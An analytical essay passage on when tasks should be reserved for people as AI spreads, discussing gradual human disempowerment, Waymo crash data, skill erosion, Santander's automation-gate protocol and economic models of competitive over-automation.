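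2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI will also pursue whatever harmful goals these systems already reward, and will do it more effectively.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to lobby for looser rules.
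6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

Every society so far has depended on human work, which makes that dependence easy to overlook. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments educate their citizens in part because they need skilled taxpayers. They also need police officers and soldiers, who have families among the public and can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would need even less from its citizens.

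All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. The objection gets stronger as the systems improve, because better machines leave less for people to do. The public would lose its influence over an army of robot soldiers even if the robots refused to fire on a peaceful crowd, because either their makers or the robots themselves would have decided which orders to refuse.

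The argument supports reserving the work of soldiers, police officers, judges and election officials, who, unlike translators of product manuals, can obstruct a government that turns on its citizens. These are not the tasks people usually have in mind. However, the economic half of the argument covers nearly all paid work, and no list of reserved posts could restore the influence people would lose if employers no longer needed them.

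A serious objection is that workers have leverage when stopping work would hurt somebody, and a strike has little force if a machine could replace them immediately and only a law prevents it. That law depends on a state that still listens to people, so reservation would fail if the state stopped listening, which is when people would need it most. The objection is weaker for soldiers and police, because physically holding the weapons gives them power even if machines could do their jobs better or more cheaply.

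Kulveit and colleagues also weaken the case for their own remedy, because they expect those who hold back from automating to lose out, as Barnett and colleagues do, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If they are right, a country that keeps its army human while others automate theirs only becomes easier to defeat.

The forecast is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Oil states are weak evidence, since Norway became rich on oil and remained a democracy. Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, which may mean that a society should secure people's influence early but doesn't have to keep them in particular jobs.

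### The case against withholding

The people harmed when a task is reserved for humans often don't know it. If the law forbids AI teachers, a child whose school can't find a human physics teacher gets no physics lessons. Much of the debate compares AI with a good professional who has plenty of time, but many people have never had access to one.

Keep The Future Human concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without human-level AI. It argues that waiting is still the better choice, because a mistake could kill everyone and almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits later. But people who die in the meantime would not. The argument also holds only where the danger is that large. Software that reads mammograms can't end civilisation, so a hospital that delays it gives up the benefit without reducing that danger.

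Another reason against keeping a task for people is freedom. An adult who tells her troubles to a machine harms nobody, and a ban would stop her for the sake of an idea of human dignity that she may not share. This is a strong reply to the argument from care. It has less force against the argument from legitimacy, since defendants don't choose their judges, although a defendant who would choose the more accurate court might reasonably ask why he can't. It doesn't answer the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues, because many people can each make a sensible choice to use AI and together lose an influence that none of them meant to give up.

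Reserving a task for people also protects those who do it now. Lawyers who warn against AI legal advice may be sincere, but their rule still protects their fees and harms clients who can't afford a lawyer. The benefits go to a small group with strong reason to lobby, while the harm is spread thinly over everyone else, so legislators should be suspicious when a profession claims that its own work must be left to people. Brookings rightly describes the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, as skilled people resisting owners who were taking control of their livelihoods, but mechanised mills also made cloth cheaper, and many of the people who bought it were poorer than the weavers.

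Finally, people are not very good at many of these tasks. They get tired and prejudiced, and two judges can give different sentences for the same crime. Software trained on past decisions can copy that prejudice and apply it to everyone, but an auditor can run the same case through it repeatedly, changing only the defendant's race, which is impossible with a judge. The perfect-system test assumes a perfect machine and doesn't account for human flaws. If an objection justifies only a delay, the test should be whether the machine does better than the people who now do the work.

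### What a ban on driverless taxis would cost

Driving is the task with the best data. Waymo runs driverless taxis and publishes their mileage. Its researchers' latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

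In an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the narrative of every reported crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, has been submitted to a journal.

The table converts both sets of rates to 100 million miles. It counts cars involved in crashes, whoever was at fault.

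| Cars in crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, Waymo's figures | 377 | 67 | 310 |
| Serious injury or death, Waymo's figures | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| Injury, Teoh and colleagues | 149 | 28 | 121 |

Each of these crashes injured at least one person. While Waymo's fleet is small, few crashes involve two of its cars, so each car kept out of a crash means roughly one fewer crash. By Waymo's figures, a ban covering 100 million miles would result in at least 310 more people being injured, about 20 of them in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The stricter count gives a total of at least 121.

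The two studies differ mainly in how they calculate the crash figure for human drivers. Waymo raises that figure to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that are not reported to police, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment. Their result rests on only 14 Waymo injury crashes, so statistical uncertainty puts the difference anywhere from about 100 to 130.

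Both estimates assume that each driverless mile replaces one driven by an average local driver. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, whom IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) mentions in explaining the result. A sober, attentive taxi driver would do better than average, so the ban would do less harm if it kept only such drivers on the road. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that Waymo's cars drive disproportionately late at night, when crashes are more common, so the timing of trips does not bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. After adjusting for timing, they still found 82% fewer injury crashes.

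Part of the gap in injury crashes exists because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Driverless taxis might also add traffic by cruising between passengers or drawing people away from buses. On either set of figures, though, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel out the reduction in injury crashes, assuming the extra traffic didn't raise the crash rate itself.

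The figures describe one company on surface streets in a few warm cities. Other operators don't publish enough mileage to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method covers every company that must report, but it can't show how often any of them crashes. There are also too few miles to show much about deaths. At the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, Waymo would have had about one in 50 million miles. It had none, which could easily be luck.

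If driverless taxis made up most of the traffic, an avoided crash would often have involved two of them. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so the number of injury crashes prevented per 100 million miles would fall to roughly 170 on Waymo's figures and 70 on the stricter ones.

Hardly anyone thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to drive a car, so safety concerns can justify only a delay, and in these cities Waymo has met any reasonable standard for ending it. The remaining reason for a ban is to protect drivers' livelihoods. If a full-time taxi driver covers 40,000 miles a year, banning 100 million driverless miles would keep 2,500 people in work for a year. It would also cause one extra injury crash for every eight jobs on Waymo's figures, or one for every twenty on those of Teoh and colleagues. A city could avoid those injuries by allowing driverless cars and paying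 the displaced drivers from a levy on fares.

### What a justified reservation must show

Supporters of reserving a task for people should be able to name what people would lose even if the machine did the work perfectly. If they can't, they should accept that the rule will end on a set date or once the machine meets a set standard of performance. The rule must also protect what they name. Requiring a human judge, for example, gives the defendant neither human judgment nor a legitimate court if the judge signs whatever the software recommends. A ban goes too far where a milder measure would do, such as a right to a human therapist or regular practice for pilots. Supporters should also give the public at least a rough estimate of the burdens the rule imposes and say who bears them.

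By these standards, the case for banning driverless taxis in Phoenix or San Francisco is weak, and the case for having people pass sentence for serious crimes is stronger. Courts pass relatively few such sentences, so automating them would save little, and the objection to using software doesn't depend on its accuracy. If software became far more accurate than judges, however, keeping human courts would mean imprisoning innocent people who would have gone free under the software.

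People who disagree about a reservation are often disagreeing about a fact and a value at once.

| Reason for a reservation | If the system were perfect | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to answer for mistakes | Fades | Can the law hold a person responsible for a machine's decision? | How much is it worth to have someone to blame? |
| Legitimacy | Remains | Would the public accept a machine's verdict? | May anyone but a person punish a person? |
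| Care from a person | Remains where the giving matters | Does machine therapy change how patients see themselves? | Is human company worth having apart from its results? |
| Skill as a backup | Fades | How fast do skills decay, and how often do systems fail? | Is doing things for oneself part of a good life? |
| Influence over institutions | Remains and grows | Do states neglect people they don't need? | How much wealth would people give up to keep a say? |

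Experiments and crash records can settle some factual questions. Surveys can show how many people hold a moral objection, but not whether they are right. The facts still matter to people who have already decided the moral question. Someone who believes that only people may punish might accept ten extra wrongful convictions a year to keep human judges, but change her mind if there were a thousand.

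## How an organisation can decide what not to automate

Managers make most of the decisions about which tasks go to AI. They usually start with costs rather than legitimacy or care, and comparing costs tends to favour automation even when they consider only the firm's long-term interest.

### Why the usual calculation favours automation

A manager choosing between a clerk and software knows the clerk's salary and the software's price. She has no figure for the clerk's knowledge of the firm's unusual cases, or for what it would take to run the process by hand if the software failed. She will probably leave both out of the comparison, which amounts to valuing them at zero.

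Ford did something like this with quality control. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the carmaker had overestimated AI and had not preserved the knowledge of experienced engineers before many of them left, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*. Ford has since hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers, according to an Associated Press article on firms that rehire after replacing people with AI (Bussewitz, 2026). Ford at least discovered its mistake quickly, because its AI tools performed worse than it expected.

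Staff can lose skills without anyone noticing while the software works. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm where the loss became obvious only after the firm stopped using a program for fixed-asset accounting, and the gap disrupted daily work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later case study by the same group, found that neither workers nor managers may acknowledge the decline. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. A hospital that tracked only its AI-assisted examinations would have missed the drop.

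A manager who foresees that workers will lose skill might still automate, because the gains come before the losses. In the simplest version of the model in *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), a worker's output is S + αu − γu². S is her skill, u is how much she uses AI (from 0 to 1), α is what the AI contributes by itself, and γ determines how quickly the benefit of further use diminishes. Her skill starts at 1 and drifts towards 1 − u as she loses practice, and the decision-maker knows this when choosing u. If α and γ are both 1 and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3, a decision-maker who discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 sets u at 0.125. Output rises at first from 1 to 1.11, then falls to 0.98. One who discounts at 0.5, as a manager might if her bonus depends on this quarter's results, sets u at 0.31, and output rises to 1.21 before falling to 0.90.

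Catrinescu extends the model to a whole firm. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035. By then its capacity for work the AI doesn't cover has fallen by 41%, which output accounts don't record. The dates are speculative because they depend on how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge, which nobody has measured.

An organisation may not be able to reverse automation by rehiring. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy their more successful peers and lose skill as they rely on AI. In that model, a period of low AI prices can leave a population dependent on AI even after prices return to their old level.

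### Santander's five gates

*When Not to Automate* proposes a protocol for estimating these losses before a firm commits to automation. Researchers at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish bank, published it in July 2026 as research, not as the bank's policy. An analyst fills in 40 fields about a role, and fixed formulas use 29 of them to calculate a net-benefit figure and four risk scores between 0 and 1. The scoring doesn't use a language model, so the same entries always produce the same decision.

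The role goes through the gates in order and stops at the first one it fails.

| Gate | Formula | Passes if | Outcome if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | (present cost − AI cost) ÷ present cost | at least 15% | Preserve |
| 2. Tacit knowledge | 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality | below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience | 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation | below 0.70 | Preserve |
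| 4. Regulatory exposure | 0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × reversal cost | below 0.70 | Hybrid |
| 5. Social capital | 0.35 × relationships + 0.35 × legitimacy + 0.30 × labour | below 0.70 | Augment |
| Composite | 0.30 × gate 2 + 0.25 × gate 3 + 0.30 × gate 4 + 0.15 × gate 5 | below 0.60 | Hybrid |

*Preserve* means a person keeps the role. *Hybrid* means AI does the work and a person supervises. *Augment* means AI helps and a person decides. *Automate* applies to a role that passes every part of the evaluation, which is repeated every quarter.

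The bank uses the net-benefit gate to avoid analysing cases where AI would bring too little benefit. If a case costs €10 now and would cost €9 with AI, the saving is only 10%, so a human keeps the role. The bank may also count other gains, such as better quality, if it can put an auditable figure on them.

Tacit knowledge is judgment that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. A role's score for it rises when the work needs expert judgment, has many exceptions and little documentation, or takes years to learn, or when errors can do serious damage. A role that requires five years' experience and carries a risk of damaging errors scores about 0.56 and passes. Senior architects who approve major system designs score 0.80, so the bank keeps them. Their score is high because four-fifths of their cases are exceptions and only a few people have the ten years' experience the role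 requires.

The resilience score is meant to measure how badly the bank would cope if the automated version failed. The staff who sort out production failures score 0.82, so they stay too. They have no manual fallback, the bank can tolerate only an hour's downtime, and five automated systems depend on them.

A loan-approval role in the UK shows how regulatory exposure is scored. The role involves using sensitive data to decide on customers' credit, so its consequences score is 1.00. Its jurisdiction score is 0.91 because of three audit bodies, past sanctions and a legal requirement for human involvement. Restoring human oversight later would cost €200,000, which scores 0.40. The weighted total is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.40, or about 0.85, so the role becomes hybrid.

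Social capital here means the trust of customers and staff. An adviser in a bank branch scores 1.00 for relationships because customers meet the adviser in person and expect a human. The role also scores 1.00 for legitimacy, and 0.67 for labour, based on 30 people in the role and a strong effect on morale. The overall score is about 0.90, which puts the role in the "augment" category.

The composite score, a weighted average of the four risk scores, is for roles where no single score is alarming. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate, but its composite is also 0.65, so it becomes hybrid. Invoice entry has a composite of 0.10, so the bank can automate it.

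### Automation debt

A bank could automate every step of a process for good reasons and then have nobody who can run it. The protocol therefore includes a measure of *automation debt*, the share of a process's working time that belongs to fully automated steps. A share of 0.80 or above triggers a warning, unless a regulator requires a person in at least one of the remaining steps.

A loan process might have five equally long steps: digitising documents, checking identity, pulling the credit record, underwriting and generating the offer. If the bank automates all five, the automated share is 1.00 and the warning appears. If consumer-credit rules require a person in underwriting, that step becomes hybrid, the automated share drops to 0.80, and the exemption cancels the warning.

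The exemption is hard to defend. If the bank kept the same underwriter by choice, the share would still be 0.80 and the warning would appear, although the bank could recover from a failure just as well. But a process that runs by machine for 99 minutes out of 100 gets no warning if a regulator requires a person for the last minute, even if that person couldn't take over the other 99.

### How far to trust the scores

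Santander's researchers agreed on the weights among themselves in early 2026, and they admit they haven't fitted them to any record of what happened after firms automated. They say they set the 0.60 composite threshold using four example roles, but three of those roles fail an earlier gate and never reach the composite. The fourth, invoice entry, scores 0.10 and would pass with almost any threshold. The composite also misses some roles with two borderline risks, which the researchers intended it to catch. A role at 0.69 on both tacit knowledge and regulatory exposure, and 0.40 on the other two, has a composite of 0.57 and goes to full automation.

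*When Not to Automate* reports in an appendix that its examples keep their outcomes if the thresholds rise by 14%. That test does not vary the analyst's entries, many of which are matters of opinion. A second analyst might rate the architects' need for expert judgment one point lower on the five-point scale, their documentation one point better, and the impact of their errors "high" instead of "critical". The architects' tacit-knowledge score would then fall from 0.80 to about 0.68, and they would pass the gate that had protected them from automation. Nobody has yet measured how often two analysts would agree.

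Some of the formulas also work against their purpose. If the people in a role currently spot new kinds of threat, the resilience score falls by about 0.17, as though losing them mattered less, which is enough to turn a failing 0.82 into a passing 0.65. The order of the gates is also a problem, because a role that fails on both regulation and customer trust stops at the regulatory gate and becomes hybrid, so the AI does the work. If the role had failed on trust alone, the decision would have stayed with a person. In the UK loan example, removing the legal requirement for human involvement lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.68, which is a pass, so for that role the protocol mostly repeats what the law already requires.

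The example roles are stylised profiles. The appendices mention a pilot in five jurisdictions, and the researchers are comparing the protocol's decisions with past automation decisions. They have published no results from either.

None of the protocol's 29 scoring fields records how accurately the AI does the task, so a role can stay human even if the machine is good at it. This makes the protocol closer to withholding in the strict sense than most business advice is. But it counts objections of principle only as possible harm to the bank. A borrower's wish to have a person judge her application raises the social-capital score because the bank could lose her trust by ignoring it, but no field records whether her objection is sound.

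I would put the protocol's value in its questions rather than its decimals.

Bussewitz quotes Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, who says that before automating, organisations spend too little time working out where people add value. Whoever fills in the fields has to ask whether a manual fallback exists and who else knows how the job works.

Frimpong calls disciplined restraint in adopting AI *strategic minimalism* and sorts organisations into four types: virtuous minimalism, balanced synergy, automation excess and performative minimalism. The last is the most useful because it describes firms that make a show of restraint without having thought about it. Frimpong also wants critical systems to keep a minimum "judgment retention ratio" but gives no formula for it. The framework avoids false precision by offering no numbers, but Frimpong also has no data on whether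 virtuous minimalists do better than other organisations.

### Building restraint into the software

A written decision not to use AI depends on staff following it. Bhatt and Sargeant propose building the limit into the AI system, an approach they call algorithmic resignation, so that the organisation doesn't have to catch misuse afterwards. For instance, a system that estimates its own uncertainty could hide any prediction below a set confidence level. Access can also depend on the user. A hospital might give junior doctors more help than senior ones, but nudge an overconfident senior doctor to look at the AI's prediction.

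Under Santander's protocol, one decision covers a whole role, whereas resignation can vary from case to case. With resignation, a loan officer could see recommendations on routine applications but none on an unusual one. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) analyses a hiring tool that can recommend yes, recommend no or make no recommendation. Without a recommendation, the manager has to make an active decision, which may help where she has information the tool lacks.

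Withholding advice can also affect how people respond to the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two, where everyone got advice, people in this group who rated themselves as financially expert switched to the AI's choice 53.3% of the time, against 38.2% of the time for self-rated experts who had always received advice. Among everyone else, the rate was lower in the group that had gone without advice on some decisions (68.1% against 73.4%), but the difference was small enough to be chance. The adviser withheld advice at random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment doesn't test whether a system can choose the right moments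 to withhold it. It does suggest that if a firm sometimes withholds AI advice to protect its experts' independence, those experts may defer to the AI more when it does give advice.

An organisation can protect skill more directly by withholding AI from a fixed number of cases. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions institutions that require people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI. In the paper's model, if workers can't leave, a firm should concentrate unaided practice on the least skilled, who have the most to learn and whom it can train most cheaply into a useful backup. If workers can leave, the firm may do better to concentrate it on more skilled workers, who choose employers partly for the skills a job builds.

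### When rivals do not hold back

Worker mobility limits all these methods, because a bank that pays to keep its people skilled can lose them to a competitor that paid nothing. In the model by Singh and colleagues, two identical firms can end up with one investing in skill and the other relying on workers the first has trained.

An internal protocol can stop a firm from misjudging its own interest, as Ford did, but it can't help much when competition really does make automating the better choice for the firm. The fields in Santander's protocol don't cover what rivals are doing, or how one bank's layoffs affect other firms' customers. If a competitor automates its lending and cuts its rates, the bank's managers can keep the protocol and change the settings. Raising the risk threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would turn failing scores into passes for all three internal roles that the examples keep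 wholly or partly human. Santander's researchers foresee this abuse and propose logging every change with the name of whoever approved it. The log would identify the manager who raised the threshold, but it wouldn't give her a reason to leave it at 0.70 while the bank was losing customers.

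## Why competing firms automate more than they would jointly choose

That bank's managers might suspect that all banks would earn more if they all automated less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) works out when this would be true. Its model extends the two-firm dilemma, in which laid-off workers were also customers, to any number of firms that can each automate part of their work.

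### How the model works

Every firm in a sector starts with the same number of tasks, all done by people, and chooses what share of them to automate. Four quantities determine its choice:

- s = w − c is the saving per automated task, where w is the wage and c is the cost of having AI do the task.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the spending the sector loses per automated task. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products.
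- N is the number of firms.
- k is the friction of fitting AI into the firm's work. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so when a firm has already automated a share a, the next task costs ka to integrate.

All N firms sell the same amount at the same price, so each receives an equal share of customers' spending. When one firm automates a task, the sector loses ℓ in sales, but that firm loses only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until the saving, s, equals its own lost sales, ℓ/N, plus the cost of integration, ka. Each firm therefore automates a share a = (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks.

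If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of ℓ. They would automate until s = ℓ + ka, which gives a share a = (s − ℓ)/k. The competitive rate is higher by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. These formulas apply when both rates lie between 0 and 1. If the formula for a rate gives more than 1, firms automate everything, and if it gives less than 0, they automate nothing.

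Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30 per task, and k is 1. Suppose also that workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of lost wages. The saving s is 0.70, and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With seven firms, each loses 0.05 in sales from a task it automates, so it automates 0.70 − 0.05 = 65% of its tasks. If the firms decided jointly, they would automate 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain per task | Workers' income, % of starting level |
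|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 75.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 63.3% |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 | 54.5% |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 | 51.2% |

The profit column shows each outcome's gain over no automation, averaged over all the firm's tasks. Owners and workers both lose from the extra automation. Seven competing firms gain 0.016 per task when they could have gained 0.061, and their workers keep 54.5% of their income instead of 75.5%.

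Competition makes the outcome worse here, contrary to what economists usually expect, because a firm with many rivals bears very little of the loss it causes. A monopolist would bear all of it and stop automating at 35%. Better AI widens the gap further. If AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates faster than its rivals can take some of their customers. All the firms try this, so they all automate more and their market shares stay the same.

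### Why foresight and promises don't help

The managers in the model know how many customers they will lose because of layoffs. But layoffs by a firm's rivals reduce its revenue by the same amount whatever the firm itself does, so automating 65% of its tasks is its dominant strategy, just as automating was for each of the two firms.

If the seven firms promise each other to stop at 35% and all keep the promise, each gains 0.061 per task. If one firm breaks the promise and automates 65%, it gains 0.106 and the other six gain only 0.046 each. If six firms automate 65% and one stays at 35%, that firm is 0.029 per task worse off than if no firm had automated. Talking can help people agree on a plan that suits them all, such as which side of the road to drive on, but it doesn't help when each of them gains by breaking the plan.

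A smaller pact has the same weakness. If four of the seven firms agreed to maximise their combined profit, they would automate 50% of their tasks and gain 0.028 each, compared with 0.016. The three outsiders would gain 0.046 without giving up anything. A member that left would gain 0.031, even after the remaining three adjusted their rates, so the pact would tend to shrink.

A binding contract among all seven would solve the problem, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that firms could write one, since rivals can't see how much of each other's work is automated. In their model firms choose only once, whereas real firms compete repeatedly, and a firm that expects its rivals to retaliate may keep to an agreement. The counterargument is that automation is hard to reverse, so retaliation can't undo a breach, and cheating is hard to spot in a crowded market. This argument is persuasive for a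 market of thousands of call centres, but less so for one with two or three large companies that publish their headcounts every year.

### Which remedies change the decision

A remedy can slow automation only if it changes what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare a range of remedies, and the table applies several of them to the seven firms.

| Remedy | Firms automate | Jointly best | Gap, in points |
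|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Retraining that raises recovered wages from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Workers receive a fifth of profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Charge of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Retraining helps displaced workers find better-paid jobs, so they cut their spending less and each layoff loses firms fewer sales. This raises the jointly best automation rate from 35% to 50%, while the rate firms actually choose rises only slightly, so the gap between the two narrows. Retraining therefore wouldn't slow automation, although it would leave the workers better off.

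Giving workers shares in their firm puts some of its profit in the hands of people who buy from the sector. If workers receive a fifth of profits, this barely narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much they would jointly choose. The gap remains even if workers receive all the profits, because they spend only half of that money in the sector, and most of that half goes to other firms. With seven firms, a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back about seven cents in sales, so no firm would share profits for this reason alone.

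A basic income raises everyone's spending by a fixed amount, whether or not they have lost a job, so a firm receives the same extra revenue however much it automates. A basic income can even widen the gap between how much firms automate and how much they would jointly choose, if the extra spending attracts new firms to the market. Payments that go only to displaced workers, however, replace lost wages, so they work like retraining in the model. A tax on profits does not reduce automation, because a firm that keeps 70 cents of every dollar of profit still earns the most at the same rate of automation.

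Only the charge per automated task closes the gap completely, because it makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. This does not establish that a government could measure automated tasks and collect the charge. A legal cap of 35%, which is not among the six remedies compared, would have the same effect on automation in a model where all firms are identical. Among real firms, a single cap would set the same limit for those that could automate cheaply and those that couldn't, whereas a charge would let them respond differently.

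Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the ranking also depends on judging every remedy only by this gap. A clerk who has already lost her job, for example, may gain more from a basic income than from a tax that saves someone else's job.

### When displaced workers find good jobs

If displaced workers recover their whole wage, ℓ is zero, and the seven firms automate 70% of their tasks, which is also what they would choose together. If the workers instead move into jobs that pay 20% more, each automated task adds to the sector's sales. The firms would jointly choose 80%, but each stops at 71% because most of the extra sales would go to its rivals. The right policy would then be a subsidy for automation.

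Much of the disagreement about the model is therefore about η. Past waves of technology eventually brought many workers better-paid jobs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that building data centres and power plants could do so again. But they expect η to stay below 1 because workers laid off in the past suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. Both can be true, since a weaver's grandchildren may earn more than the weaver did even if the weaver never recovers. A firm deciding whether to automate this year is affected by what its former employees spend in the next few years, so the workers' own losses matter more in the model than their grandchildren's gains.

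Wages might also fall as more people look for work, which would make automation less attractive. This would narrow the gap, but close it only if wages fell to the cost of AI. In the worked example, people who kept their jobs would then earn 0.30 instead of 1.

### Where the lost spending goes

The worked example assumes that workers spend half their income in one sector, but few real industries receive nearly that much. A bank clerk spends most of her wages on rent, food and transport, and perhaps 2% on banking. With λ at 0.02, the seven firms would automate 69.8% of their tasks, against a joint optimum of 68.6%, so an agreement among banks would change little. Most of the damage from the clerk's lost wages falls on other industries, so no single industry could solve the problem by agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say this wider damage makes the real problem larger than the one they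 model, which is right if spending falls across the whole economy.

Automation moves income from workers to owners, who could spend it themselves, so total spending in the economy might not fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that people who can already afford what they need put extra income into luxuries, savings and assets, and that a maker of cheap clothes can't quickly start selling yachts. The clothing maker's sales would still fall, even though a yacht builder's would rise.

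The most serious objection is that if owners save more, interest rates fall, and other people borrow to build houses and factories until total spending recovers. The June 2026 version of *The AI Layoff Trap* accepts that a corrective tax has no justification in such an economy. The loss is real only if interest rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or if displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. The March version said the effect persists even when credit markets are complete. The later appendix narrows that claim considerably, and its argument is informal because the model has no saving or interest rate.

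The model also leaves out what customers gain. In its basic form, firms produce as much after automating as before, so prices fall when spending falls. Anyone who still has an income can then buy the same goods for less. The conclusion that both owners and workers lose therefore applies to the money they receive, not necessarily to how much they can buy.

### When AI becomes very cheap

As AI becomes easier to fit into a firm's work, k falls and both rates rise. If k drops from 1 to 0.65 in the worked example, competing firms automate everything, although they would jointly choose 54%. The joint choice rises to 70% at k = 0.5 and 100% at k = 0.35, where the gap disappears. By then, workers' income has fallen to 30% of its starting level.

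At that point, a charge on automation can't raise the firms' combined profits, because full automation already maximizes them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the remaining problem is distribution, and recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits, although neither measure slowed automation earlier. A government that introduced an automation tax during the transition might therefore need to replace it later.

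They also say that even a planner who cared about workers would then automate everything. That conclusion requires savings that can grow without limit, but in their own formula the saving per task can't exceed the wage. In the worked example, even with free AI and no friction, a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income the same as a dollar of profit would choose no automation. This is partly because the calculation ignores lower prices, so the result is weak grounds for a ban. But it shows that the change of remedy depends on how much weight the planner gives workers' income.

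### Over-automation without rivals

Other economists have argued that firms automate too much even when they have no competitors. In a model by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe it, people who lose their jobs often can't borrow enough to live on while they move to new work, and firms ignore that hardship when they decide how fast to automate. A firm with no competitors would ignore it too, so merging all the firms in a sector would remove the demand problem but not this one.

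Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have proposed two other causes. One is that developers put too much effort into "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much, such as a phone menu that is barely cheaper than a receptionist. The other is that firms automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. A firm can save a great deal this way without producing more, because most of what it saves is income the workers lose.

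These accounts justify restraint by citing harm to workers or poor technology. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas aim to show that firms would want restraint for the sake of their own profits, which could make it easier to win firms' support. The distinction is less clear if interest rates can fall, because their case then relies on workers being unable to borrow, which is the problem Beraja and Zorzi start with. Mediocre technology also matters to both accounts. In the worked example, the firms would jointly prefer no automation at all only if AI cost more than 65% of a wage. The most extreme version of the trap, in which everyone automates but everyone would have been better off if nobody had, therefore requires AI that is only somewhat cheaper than people.

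### What employment figures show in 2026

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as a sign of where firms are heading. Such statements are weak evidence because, according to the French Treasury (DG Trésor), firms sometimes blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons.

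Payroll records are more informative. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which tend to grow faster than others, so the 6% probably overstates growth in the economy as a whole.

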